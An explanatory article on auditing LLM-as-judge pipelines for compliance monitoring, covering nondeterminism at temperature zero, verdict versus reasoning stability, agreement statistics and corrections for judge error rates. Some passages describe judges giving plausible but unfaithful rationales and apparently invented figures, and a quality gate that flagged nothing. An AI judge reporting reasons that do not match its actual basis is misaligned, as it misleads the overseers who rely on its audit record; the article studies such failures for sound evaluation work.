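# Reliability and auditability of automated evaluation pipelines in compliance and high-stakes monitoring

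## What an automated evaluation pipeline does and what an auditor asks of it

An automated evaluation pipeline is a system of software and people that uses a language model to check texts or decisions against a written standard. The model, called the judge, receives a text and a criterion and returns a verdict, which can be a pass or fail, a score, or a preference between two texts. It usually also returns a rationale, a few sentences explaining the verdict. Other parts of the pipeline determine which text the judge receives, what the criterion requires, how software reads the reply, and what a person does with the result. Any of these parts can produce a wrong answer even when the model works as intended.

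Organisations delegate this work mainly because they have too much of it. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK's advertising regulator, runs an in-house system that captures online ads and uses AI models to flag possible rule breaches. ASA experts then decide whether to act. The system scanned 28 million ads in 2024, according to an ASA briefing, and 59.6 million in 2025, according to the ASA's performance figures. The regulator believes that people alone could not review what appears online every day, and that AI cannot make the careful judgements its work requires. In one trial, the ASA had language models assess nearly 6,000 alcohol-related ads against the alcohol section of the advertising code. Around 96% of the alcohol ads probably complied and 1–3% appeared to break the rules. The model also found problem ads that had drawn no public complaint.

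Financial supervisors are also adopting AI. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 628 organisations, including 130 central banks and other regulators. Among these authorities, 31% were piloting or using AI for market surveillance and misconduct detection, a category that includes older techniques as well as language models. Seventy percent of regulators and the same share of financial firms were worried about unreliable output.

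The other reasons are the cost and inconsistency of human review. Human evaluation is valuable but expensive to scale, as Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, a position paper by practitioners who validate language-model systems for financial institutions. Human reviewers also disagree with each other, and the same reviewer may read a vague rule differently on different days. An automated judge solves this problem only if it is consistent itself, which should not be assumed.

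### One message through the chain

An imaginary bank sends 10,000 messages to customers in a month and has a rule against misleading statements about its products. Checking them all by hand, at two minutes each, would take one person 333 hours, or about nine working weeks, so the bank uses an automated judge instead.

One of the messages tells a customer that a savings account pays 5% and that she can withdraw the money whenever she needs it. Under the product terms, anyone who withdraws in the first year loses 90 days' interest. The message is misleading, but its wording alone doesn't show that. If the pipeline sends the judge the message without the product terms, the judge can reach the right verdict only by luck, so an auditor first needs to establish what the judge receives.

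Often the judge needs the earlier conversation too. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on simulated customer-service dialogues and reports a case in which an assistant promised to send an upload link to "this call channel". The judge called this a breach because the rule referred to the channel the customer had selected, but an earlier step had made the call channel the only one available. The judge made this mistake with the whole conversation available. A pipeline that splits conversations into single messages would remove the information needed to avoid it.

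The evidence is the content that should decide the verdict, here the message and the product terms. The input also contains cues, which are details that should not affect the verdict, such as the date, the sender's name or a tag showing that a chatbot drafted the message.

"Misleading" is too loose to apply 10,000 times, so the bank next breaks the rule into a rubric of narrower questions, such as whether the message states a rate or fee that differs from the terms, or whether it promises a benefit but omits a condition attached to it. Shergadwala (2026) built rubrics this way in *The Stability Trap*, a study of judges that audit AI writing tools for human-resources departments. A language model drafted yes-or-no questions from the written instructions, and subject experts checked them. He excluded 1-to-5 scales as ambiguous, and also excluded conditional rules. Suppose the bank must add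 a warning whenever the customer is over 70. A judge given only the message cannot determine whether a missing warning is a breach, because that depends on the customer's age.

The prompt joins the rubric to the text and prescribes the form of the reply. Payzun and colleagues list sensitivity to the prompt's wording among the known faults of judges, and advise teams to keep every version of a prompt and test rewordings. The bank then picks a model and its settings, including the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. The bank may well not own the model. Outside suppliers account for 39% of the AI systems that UK financial firms reported to the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and for 53% of those the firms rated highly material, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a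 law firm's summary. If a supplier updates the model, the bank has a different judge, and Payzun and colleagues would treat any such replacement as a controlled change, with fresh tests on known failures and high-risk cases.

In Shergadwala's design, the judge replies with a structured record containing the question, the justification and the answer. A small program, the parser, then extracts the answer. The parser is easy to overlook, but if it counts every reply it cannot read as a pass, a hundred garbled replies will be recorded as a hundred clean messages, and the monthly report will not show the error.

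A threshold determines when the answers lead to action. The bank might flag a message if any rubric question fails, or only if two do. A stricter threshold catches more misleading messages but also wrongly flags more acceptable ones, so someone at the bank has to decide which error is preferable, which is a policy choice even if it looks like a technical setting.

Flagged messages go to a compliance officer, who reads the rationale and confirms or overturns the verdict. In the ASA trial, AI likewise screened every ad and experts reviewed the ones it flagged. Reviewers who see only flagged items can dismiss false alarms, but they won't see breaches that the judge passed. To find those, the bank must also have people read a random sample of the messages that passed.

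The pipeline's final output is a number, such as "2.1% of messages broke the rule in September". The board sees little else. Payzun and colleagues warn that averages can hide rare but severe failures, and they want reports to include results by category and the worst cases as well. A 2.1% breach rate is more serious if the breaches are concentrated in messages to recently bereaved customers than if they are rounding errors in quoted rates.

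Testing the model alone is not enough, because any part of the pipeline can fail. A working group of the AI Consortium, which brings together UK financial regulators and outside members, favoured testing both the whole system and its individual parts, since suppliers and firms can update the parts independently (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

### Three uses, and who pays for a mistake

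*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) lists benchmarking, compliance monitoring and decision support as uses in which an unreliable judge does serious damage. The bank could run the same pipeline, rubric and model for all three, but people would use the verdicts differently.

In benchmarking, the bank compares two chatbots to find out which misleads customers less. Both answer the same questions, and the judge scores the answers. No single verdict matters much. An error that affects both chatbots equally doesn't change the ranking, but a bias toward one chatbot's style can make the judge pick the wrong one. Every customer who talks to that chatbot is then more likely to be misled.

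*Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026) describes a careful version of this use for fraud and anti-money-laundering teams. Before a new model goes live, human investigators decide a set of cases, ordinary code checks fixed requirements such as complete fields and the presence of citations, and a panel of judges scores the output against a rubric that investigators wrote. The team then promotes the new model or rolls it back, and continues monitoring after release. This release gate does not replace investigators or final compliance review. A good score on a general benchmark cannot replace the gate either, because, as Payzun and colleagues point out, it is little evidence of whether the deployed system finds the right documents or refers uncertain cases to a person.

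Compliance monitoring determines whether individual items, such as messages, broke a rule, so each verdict affects someone. If the judge passes the savings message, the customer doesn't learn of the penalty until she withdraws her money. An employee may have to explain himself when the judge flags an honest message.

Small error rates also add up quickly when a case has many parts. Yang and colleagues gave judges 318 dialogues from airline, healthcare and insurance settings and asked them which guideline applied to each assistant turn and whether the turn violated it. On the insurance dialogues, GPT-5, a model from August 2025, was right on about 92% of compliant turns and caught about 84% of violations, but it got every turn right in only 30% of the conversations. The dialogues were synthetic, and the researchers deliberately chose violations that were difficult to spot, so these figures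 can't be used to predict results at the bank.

In decision support, the pipeline's verdict is advice to the person making the decision. For example, the pipeline might check a message before an employee sends it and recommend sending or rewriting it. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) presents a prototype at Erste Bank that checks corporate loan applications against the bank's internal lending policies. A wrong verdict there could lead the bank to refuse a sound business a loan, or let through an exception that the credit officer should have seen. The officer formally makes the decision, but adds little protection against wrong verdicts if they have stopped questioning the advice.

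Most of the newer systems seem to work this way. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. Lewis Silkin reports that most of these agents recommend actions while people decide, and that only 2% of firms gave agents broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the detailed findings draw on 105 full responses and describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

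### The right answer, and the same answer again

A pipeline is reliable if it gives the same answer each time it gets the same input, and valid if that answer is right. People often confuse the two, but a pipeline can be very reliable and still often be wrong.

Suppose 300 of the bank's 10,000 messages are misleading. The judge catches 270 of them and misses 30. It also wrongly flags 485 of the 9,700 honest messages, or 5%. The report therefore shows 755 breaches, a rate of 7.55% when the true rate is 3%, and nearly two-thirds of the flagged messages are honest. A second run flags the same 755 messages, so the pipeline is perfectly reliable even though it reports more than double the true rate.

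A judge that passed every message would be just as repeatable, and it would be right 97% of the time because 97% of the messages are honest. It would also miss every breach, so overall accuracy is a poor guide when breaches are rare.

If a message has one correct verdict and the judge passes it on Tuesday but fails it on Wednesday, one of those verdicts is wrong. A judge that gives the same verdict on both days could still be wrong both times. For this reason, Shergadwala separates consistency from correctness and treats a low spread of scores across runs only as a sign that the signal is reproducible.

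Explanations need a similar distinction between plausible ones, which convince the reader, and faithful ones, which give the actual reason for the verdict. Suppose the judge fails the savings message and writes that it omits the withdrawal penalty. This is true, and any compliance officer would accept it. But if the judge passes the identical message once the bank removes the "drafted by chatbot" tag, then the tag made the difference, and the explanation is true of the message but unfaithful to the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues call the systematic production of such plausible but unfaithful explanations rationalisation bias.

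A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In one insurance dialogue from Yang and colleagues, the assistant ended a call politely after arranging a transfer. The judge correctly found no violation, but it applied the rule on transfers instead of the rule on closing a call. The error did no harm here, but the two rules might give different verdicts on another call.

### The auditor's five questions

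An auditor arriving at the bank did not build the pipeline and has no reason to trust it. She needs answers to five questions, and a good answer to one does not answer the others.

1. Does the verdict repeat? She sends the same messages through several times with nothing changed. For each message she counts how often the verdict agrees, which is verdict stability, and how often the judge cites the same grounds, which is reasoning stability. Totals will not do, because two runs can each flag 755 messages and flag different ones.

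2. Is the verdict correct? She has experts label a sample of messages without seeing what the judge decided. The sample must include messages that the judge passed, or the 30 missed breaches stay invisible. If the experts cannot agree on what "misleading" means, the bank has to repair its rule before anyone can measure the judge.

3. Does the verdict ignore what it should ignore? She changes the tag, the date or the sender's name and leaves the evidence alone. Verdict and rationale should stay the same, a property called cue invariance. In benchmarking the most dangerous cue is the name of the system that wrote the text.

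4. Do the stated reasons match the real ones? Reading rationales cannot settle this, however sensible they sound. She can test the stated reason by adding the withdrawal penalty to the savings message and running it again. If its absence was really the ground for failing the message, the corrected version should pass.

5. Can an outsider rebuild the verdict? For this she needs an audit record: the message and product terms as the judge received them, the versions of rubric, prompt and model, the settings, the raw reply, the threshold and whatever the compliance officer did. Legal duties to keep such records vary, but the practical need does not. When a customer complains two years later, the supplier may have withdrawn the model, and a bank that stored only "pass" will have no way to show how it got there.

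## Whether the same input gets the same verdict and the same reasons

An auditor who sends the savings message through the bank's pipeline twice may get a fail and then a pass, even though nobody changed the message, the rubric or the model. Some of this variation is deliberate. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. At a temperature of zero, the software instead always takes the most likely token, which should produce the same reply to the same input every time but in practice often doesn't.

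### Why temperature zero is not enough

Most of the remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,230 plus 4 rounds back to 1,230, and so does adding a second 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from an AI company, includes a list of eight numbers that can produce 102 different totals depending on the order of addition.

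To save time, the server groups requests from many customers into a batch, and the software splits up the sums differently for large and small batches. The bank's message can therefore produce slightly different numbers at a busy hour and at a quiet one. Engineers often blame the graphics chips instead, because a chip's many cores may finish their work in an unpredictable order. But when Thinking Machines Lab had a chip multiply the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times, the results were identical each time.

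Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this, because a seed controls the random draw but not the arithmetic, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out. Some software keeps the order of additions the same at every batch size, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that the programs that serve models have begun to adopt this method. It can slow the server a lot. *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes a faster method, describes a server that could produce 931 tokens a second with eleven requests in its batch. When one of the eleven required a repeatable answer, output fell to about 415 tokens a second, and all eleven customers waited longer. A bank that runs its own model might accept that delay for compliance checks, but a bank that rents one depends on what the supplier offers, and some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero, according to *M-GATE* (2026).

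Differences this small matter only when the model is close to a tie. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them on several chips and found a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. The same pattern appears in verdicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a model that returns the probability that a criterion is met, running it five times on the same answers. About 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, and in each case the average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5.

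A judge that writes its rationale before its verdict has many more chances to diverge between runs. When two words early in the rationale are almost equally likely, different runs can pick different ones, which can change the rest of the explanation and sometimes the verdict.

### How often verdicts change

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how much variation remains when a team does everything it normally can to prevent it. Ayyagari ran four judge models from Google and Anthropic at temperature zero with their versions fixed, and each judged the same stored answers ten times. On two of the three benchmarks, the judge compared an answer with a reference answer and chose the better one. For every pair of runs, Ayyagari counted how often the two verdicts on an item differed.

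On the Arena-Hard benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different verdicts in 0.13% of these comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 4.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranged from about 5% to almost 10%, depending on the benchmark. A low temperature is therefore a poor guide to how stable a particular judge will be, and the bank has to measure its own judge's stability. Ayyagari used a single cloud platform and did not isolate the causes. The platform may also have reused some stored replies, which would make the true rates higher than the measured ones.

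The changes were concentrated in a few items. On items where Gemini's verdict ever changed, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, which implies that roughly seven in eight items never changed. In benchmarking, Gemini's changes largely cancelled out, so its top-ranked models were the same in all ten runs, but the less stable Sonnet judges reshuffled their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs. In compliance monitoring, changes don't cancel out in this way, because an employee whose message failed in one bad run gets no benefit from the thousands of verdicts that stayed the same.

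Verdicts vary more at higher temperatures. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. At temperature zero, the verdicts changed less often but still changed. The main runs also shuffled which answer came first, so some of the 13.6% reflects a preference for a position rather than chance.

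These percentages are not directly comparable with Ayyagari's. If nine runs pass a message and one fails it, Yagubyan would report 10%, because one run in ten departs from the majority. Ayyagari would report 20%, because 9 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree. A supplier who quotes a "flip rate" should say which formula produced it.

A bank can reduce the variation by running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict. In Yagubyan's data, eleven runs were enough on average to match the majority verdict of all fifty runs with 95% probability, and the least stable questions needed fifteen. But voting makes the judge's more common verdict even more common, whether or not it is correct. If the judge flags a misleading message in 60% of independent runs, a majority vote of eleven runs would flag it about 75% of the time. If the judge flags it in only 40% of runs, the vote would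 flag it about 25% of the time, less often than a single run would.

Rerunning only the flagged messages takes fewer runs, but it can only remove flags. If the bank acts only when a second run also fails the message, its chance of catching a breach that each run flags 60% of the time drops to 36%, and it never rechecks a breach that passed the first run. It would be better to send any message whose runs disagree to a person, since those are the close cases.

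### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

A judge can return the same verdict every time but give different reasons for it. Shergadwala, who works at the HR software company Workday, tested for this in January 2026 with two HR applications built for the experiment. One turned feedback on an employee into a performance review, and the other turned an employee's work history and goals into a "career vision statement". He created 80 fictional employee profiles, 50 for the reviews and 30 for the career statements, and had each of four models write a text for every profile, giving 320 outputs.

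The same four models then acted as judges: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and a small version of DeepSeek R1. All are now well behind the best available models. Each judge evaluated every output 90 times at temperature zero, in groups of 5, 10, 20, 25 and 30 runs, for 115,200 judgements in all. Each application had eight objective questions, such as whether the text stayed within a word limit, and seven subjective ones, such as whether it showed empathy.

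For verdicts, Shergadwala's main measure was percentage agreement, the share of repeated runs that gave the same answer to a question. If 18 of 20 runs say "yes", agreement is 90%. Reasons are harder to compare because the same reason can come in different words. His program handled them in three steps:

1. It extracted the core of each justification. For word limits this was the number the judge stated, for checks on required content it was the quoted phrase, and for most questions of tone or style it was the judge's assertion without punctuation and filler words.
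2. It converted each extract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped extracts whose lists were almost identical.
3. It divided the size of the largest group by the number of runs. If 12 of 20 justifications fell into the largest group, reasoning stability was 60%.

Average verdict agreement was above 99% for both kinds of question in both applications, but reasoning stability varied greatly in the results from all 90 runs.

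| Question | Same verdict | Same grounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Is the review 200 words or fewer? | 99.57% | 19.38% |
| Is the career statement 500 words or fewer? | 99.99% | 29.84% |
| Does the career statement feel action-oriented? | 100% | 35.24% |
| Does the review avoid absolute terms such as "always"? | 100% | 46.52% |
| Is the career headline a punchy slogan? | 99.95% | 83.26% |
| Does the career statement quote a career goal exactly? | 97.61% | 96.40% |
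| Does the review's growth section open with the required phrase? | 99.77% | 99.21% |

The subjective questions ranged from 35% to 83%. Of the ten questions where the program compared quoted phrases, seven were above 90%, mostly because the judge had a specific item to find in the text. The career-goal question had the least stable verdicts, but the phrases quoted to support them were among the most stable, so an auditor can't infer the stability of verdicts from the stability of quotes, or the reverse.

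The smallest judge also has a weakness that the averages don't show. Its agreement fell to 88.6% on a question that required the review's first sentence to contain both the employee's name and the review period.

The word-count results are the clearest. Shergadwala gives the example of a judge that counts 185 words on one run and 192 on another. Both counts are under the 200-word limit, so the verdict is the same. But when a text is close to the limit, a seven-word difference can turn a breach into a pass. Near-perfect agreement on a word limit may therefore mean only that most of the texts were well under it.

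He calls this combination of steady verdicts and shifting reasons the stability trap. The people running a judge can see that something is wrong when its verdict changes, but they get no warning when it always returns "yes" with a made-up supporting number, and the false figure stays in the audit record.

### High agreement can hide every disagreement about fails

Percentage agreement has a weakness when almost everything passes, because two runs will then agree on most items whatever they do with the rest. Researchers therefore often add a statistic that corrects for chance. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), for example, uses percentage agreement and Fleiss' kappa. Shergadwala reports kappa too, but prefers a statistic called Gwet's AC1. Both have the same form:

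(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For both kappa and AC1, a score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, but they estimate chance agreement differently. Kappa assumes that each run assigns passes and fails at random, at the rates seen in the data. With two possible verdicts, its estimate is the pass rate squared plus the fail rate squared. AC1 assumes that raters agree by chance only when they are uncertain, and its estimate is twice the pass rate times the fail rate. When nearly everything passes, kappa's estimate is close to 1 and AC1's is close to 0.

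Suppose the bank runs its judge twice on the same 1,000 messages. Both runs pass 996 of them, and each run fails two messages that the other passes. Observed agreement is therefore 0.996. The overall pass rate is 0.998 and the fail rate is 0.002.

- For kappa, chance agreement is 0.998² + 0.002² = 0.996008. Kappa is (0.996 − 0.996008) / (1 − 0.996008), or about −0.002.
- For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.998 × 0.002 = 0.003992. AC1 is (0.996 − 0.003992) / (1 − 0.003992), or about 0.996.

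The judge's consistency across the two runs looks almost perfect on AC1 but no better than chance on kappa. The two runs had no fails in common. If each fail led the bank to investigate an employee, the two runs would have led it to investigate entirely different people.

Shergadwala found a milder version of this conflict. When the judge assessed whether a career headline began with an active verb, agreement was 99.80% and AC1 was 0.996, but kappa was only 0.523. He concluded that low kappa values in this kind of work are statistical artefacts of lopsided data, not evidence that the judge disagrees with itself. Statisticians call this effect the kappa paradox, and he is right that a low kappa doesn't mean the runs disagreed often, but it would be a mistake to dismiss the low value.

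Comparing the bank's two runs with another pair that disagrees on just as many messages but reproduces six fails shows why. Agreement on fails is the share of all fail verdicts in a pair of runs for which the other run also gave a fail.

| | No fail reproduced | Six fails reproduced |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passed by both runs | 996 | 990 |
| Failed by both runs | 0 | 6 |
| Failed by only one run | 4 | 4 |
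| Percentage agreement | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.002 | 0.748 |
| Agreement on fails | 0 | 0.750 |

Kappa can distinguish a useless alarm from a fairly good one, but percentage agreement and AC1 cannot. With two verdicts, 1 − kappa = (1 − agreement on fails) / pass rate, so kappa and the agreement on fails are nearly equal when the pass rate is close to 1. A low kappa on data with few fails is therefore good evidence that the runs did not reproduce the fails, which the bank bought the system to catch.

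Shergadwala's kappa averages also need care because he entered a kappa of 1.0 wherever perfect agreement left it undefined. This happens when every run passes every item, since the formula then divides zero by zero. A value of 1.0 is a fair description of the agreement, but a set with no fails can't show whether the judge would fail the same item again. A judge that passed everything without reading it would get 100% agreement, an AC1 of 1 and, under this rule, a kappa of 1. For the performance reviews, six of the seven subjective questions have perfect scores on all three measures.

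The bank should report agreement on fails separately, with the counts. Suppose two runs each flag 755 of the month's 10,000 messages but have only 400 in common. Overall agreement is still 92.9%, but agreement on fails is 53% (400 of 755). *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) had a judge classify 200 items again and similarly reported its consistency for each label as well as overall. A percentage based on four fails means little, so where fails are very rare, the bank needs a test set with enough known breaches to give a meaningful figure.

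The bank will also need these repeat figures as a baseline for later tests. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether judges change their verdicts when someone rewords the request, compares each judge with its own agreement on repeated identical requests and recommends reporting stability against that figure. Without the baseline, an auditor who changes a label and sees 3% of verdicts change can't tell whether the label caused the changes or whether 3% would have changed anyway.

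### When different reasons are a problem

Low reasoning stability can reflect errors, or it can reflect several valid reasons for the same verdict. If one run justifies its verdict by saying a review has 185 words and another says 192, at least one justification is false. But one run might call a career statement action-oriented because of the verb "transform" and another because of "lead", and both could be right. In the savings message, one run could cite the missing interest penalty and another the promise that the customer can withdraw whenever she needs to, and a compliance officer would accept either reason.

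Shergadwala's method of grouping reasons probably lowers some scores as well. He set a very strict similarity threshold so that the program would treat "155" and "156" as different, then applied the same threshold to prose. Two sentences that make the same point in different words may therefore count as different reasons. He gives a similar explanation for the 72% score on the question about which fields a review contained, suggesting that the judges may have alternated between listing the fields and stating that all of them were present.

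Measured stability also depends on the number of runs. Reasoning stability for the 200-word limit was 33% over five runs and 19% over all ninety. With five runs, the largest group is always at least 20% of the total, so short tests overstate the stability of an unstable judge. Two suppliers' scores are comparable only if they used the same number of runs.

When the score is low, an auditor should read the justifications and check each reason the judge cited for the same verdict against the text. If all the reasons are true and relevant, several good reasons support the verdict, and the judge cites a different one each time. If they contradict each other or refer to things that aren't in the text, the verdict has no dependable support, even if it never changes.

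The larger limitation is that Shergadwala did not measure accuracy. He compared the judges with themselves rather than with correct answers, so 99% agreement on empathy or tone doesn't show that the judges identified either correctly. He also didn't test his explanation for the word counts, that judges invent numbers to justify a decision they have already made. The judges wrote the justification before the answer, so a bad count may equally have come first and led to the verdict.

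### What to give to code and what to leave to the judge

Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code to check anything a program can verify exactly, such as word limits, data formats and required phrases. The judge would handle questions that depend on meaning, such as tone, reading comprehension and whether a sentence uses the active voice. He also advises product teams to have their applications return structured data where possible, so that code can do more of the checking.

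There is a very strong case for using code to count. A program gives the same number every time, costs almost nothing to run, and produces a figure anyone can verify. Code should also handle exact matches. When the judges looked for a career goal, they usually cited the same words, but their verdicts on that question were the least stable in the study. A text search would have returned the same answer on all 90 runs.

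Code needs a precise rule, so someone has to decide whether "follow-up" is one word or two, and whether the limit includes the heading. It's better to settle this once in the program than to let a judge settle it differently on each run. But if the programmer misread the rule, the code will repeat the mistake on every run.

The advice to reserve judges for questions of meaning has weaker support. Shergadwala concludes that reasoning stability on questions of style was robust, but twelve of his fourteen subjective questions scored below 71%, and seven scored below 54%. Even if strict grouping explains part of this, the results don't establish that the judges handled these questions well. The questions are left to judges because no program can answer them, which is a reason to check the judges' verdicts against human ones. He also didn't test a pipeline that divides the work between programs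 and judges as he proposes.

Many rules need both code and a judge. For the savings message, code can confirm that the advertised 5% matches the product table and search for the bank's standard sentence about the withdrawal penalty. If an employee writes instead that the customer would "give up three months of interest", the search finds nothing even though he has mentioned the penalty. The judge also has to read messages that contain the standard sentence, because a message can include it and still promise that the customer can withdraw at any time without losing anything.

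## Whether the verdict is correct, and how to correct for its errors

Repeated runs can't show how often the judge is wrong. For that, the bank has to compare its verdicts with labels from experts who haven't seen them. The comparison gives three figures:

- Sensitivity is the share of real breaches that the judge flags.
- Specificity is the share of honest messages that the judge passes.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that are real breaches.

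Precision depends on both the judge and how common breaches are. Suppose only 1% of the bank's 10,000 messages break the rule this month, instead of the 3% in the earlier example. The judge still has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Breaks the rule | Honest | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Passed | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

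Only 90 of the 585 flags (15%) are correct. The same judge's precision was 36% when 3% of messages broke the rule, and it would be 95% on a test set where half the messages are breaches. A supplier's precision figure therefore means little unless the supplier also gives the breach rate at which it was measured.

Sensitivity is hard to measure when breaches are rare. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain only about ten breaches. If the judge caught nine, the 95% confidence interval (a range calculated so that it contains the true value in about 95% of samples) would run from about 60% to 98%. The bank can add known breaches from complaints and past investigations, but if these all come from messages the judge flagged, its measured sensitivity on them will be 100% regardless of how many other breaches it missed.

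The test messages should also resemble the bank's own work. In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) had judges choose the better of two answers using a supplied document, much as the bank's judge must check a message against the product terms. The best model they tried, OpenAI's o1, scored about 55% on a measure that credits only consistently correct choices. Newer models may do much better, but the bank shouldn't assume so from tests without documents.

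### When the experts disagree

Experts make mistakes too, and even a low error rate can distort the judge's measured sensitivity when breaches are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are real breaches, and the experts find them all but also mislabel 1% of the honest messages. They would report 199 breaches, 99 of them false. The judge flags 90 of the real breaches and, if its errors are unrelated to the experts' errors, only about five of the false ones. Its measured sensitivity would be 95 out of 199, or 48%, when the true figure is 90%.

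Checking every reported breach a second time removes many of these errors. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of conversations, the first reviewers raised 147 suspected faults. A second check, which tried to refute each one, confirmed 85.

The bank could have two experts label each message independently and a third decide the disputed ones. Kappa summarizes how well the first two agree, but somebody should also read the disputes. If one expert missed a clause in the product terms, a short discussion will settle the dispute. If the experts understand "misleading" differently, the bank has to rewrite the rule and start the labelling again.

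Some disputes will remain, because reasonable people differ about whether a warning in small print is enough. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, assume that the experts agree or that a fixed procedure settles their differences. They acknowledge that where experts disagree systematically, the target may have to be a distribution of human judgements instead of one right answer. A simpler precaution is to calculate the error rates twice, counting the disputed messages first as breaches and then as honest. If the judge looks acceptable in only one of these calculations, the bank can't yet claim that the judge is acceptable.

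### Recovering the true breach rate

With 585 flags, the monthly report would show a breach rate of 5.85%, almost six times the true rate. The bank can estimate the true rate from this figure if it knows the judge's error rates. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges.

Let θ be the true breach rate, p the share of messages the judge flags, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. Flags come from breaches that the judge catches and from honest messages that it wrongly flags:

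p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives:

p = (Se + Sp − 1) × θ + (1 − Sp)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the bank this is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0085 / 0.85, which is 0.01, the true rate. The formula corrects only the total and doesn't show which 495 of the 585 flagged messages are honest.

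The estimate also depends heavily on using the right value for specificity. In the table below, the true breach rate is always 1%, and the bank enters a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% into the formula. Only the judge's actual error rates change.

| Actual sensitivity | Actual specificity | Flags | Estimated breach rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 95% | 585 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 94% | 684 | 2.2% |
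| 90% | 96% | 486 | −0.2% |
| 80% | 95% | 575 | 0.9% |

An error of one percentage point in specificity more than doubles the estimated number of breaches or makes it negative, because one percent of the 9,900 honest messages is 99 false flags, about as many as there are real breaches. A ten-point error in sensitivity hardly changes the estimate. To measure specificity to within one point either way, the bank would need expert labels on about 1,800 honest messages.

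*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not. Its error rates came from 164 labelled pairs, where it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. Three errors in 94 is compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 1% to 9%, so the study recalculated the result 10,000 times with randomly varied error rates to get a confidence interval. Each time, it also drew a new sample of whole papers instead of single pairs, because pairs from the same paper aren't independent. At the bank, several messages by one employee wouldn't be independent either.

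No correction works if the pipeline can't raise a flag. Zhang and colleagues compared the ordering agent's automatic quality gate with a human review of the same 100 conversations. The gate flagged none of them, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. For the bank, zero flags would produce an impossible estimate of −5.9%. A judge with 95% specificity should flag about 500 of 10,000 messages even if all of them are honest, so a month with no flags would suggest a broken pipeline.

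This had happened to the ordering agent. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected fault in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or order confirmation, but the rubric had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate didn't use the scores anyway, because its programmers had set it to fail only when the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed check.

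### Using the expert labels directly

Prediction-powered inference corrects the total without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Experts label a random sample of the messages the judge has assessed, and the bank measures the difference between the two totals. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 messages the experts find 10 breaches and the judge flags 58. The judge overstates the rate by 4.8 percentage points, and subtracting this from its overall rate of 5.85% gives a corrected rate of 1.05%.

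A refinement called PPI++ starts from the experts' own rate and adjusts it by comparing how often the judge flags messages in the large set and in the labelled sample:

estimate = expert rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate in large set − judge's rate in sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the experts' labels. If the two are unrelated, λ is zero and the bank uses the experts' rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples the basic method gives estimates that vary less than Rogan-Gladen's, and that with the best λ, PPI++ is as precise as the most efficient method the paper derives.

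Their formulas, together with Lee and colleagues' formula for Rogan-Gladen, show how this affects the bank. Suppose experts label 1,000 random messages and the judge rates 10,000 others. The margins of error are approximate because the sample contains so few breaches.

| Method | 95% margin around a true rate of 1% |
|---|---:|
| Expert labels alone | ±0.62 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±1.7 points |
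| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±1.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±0.58 points |

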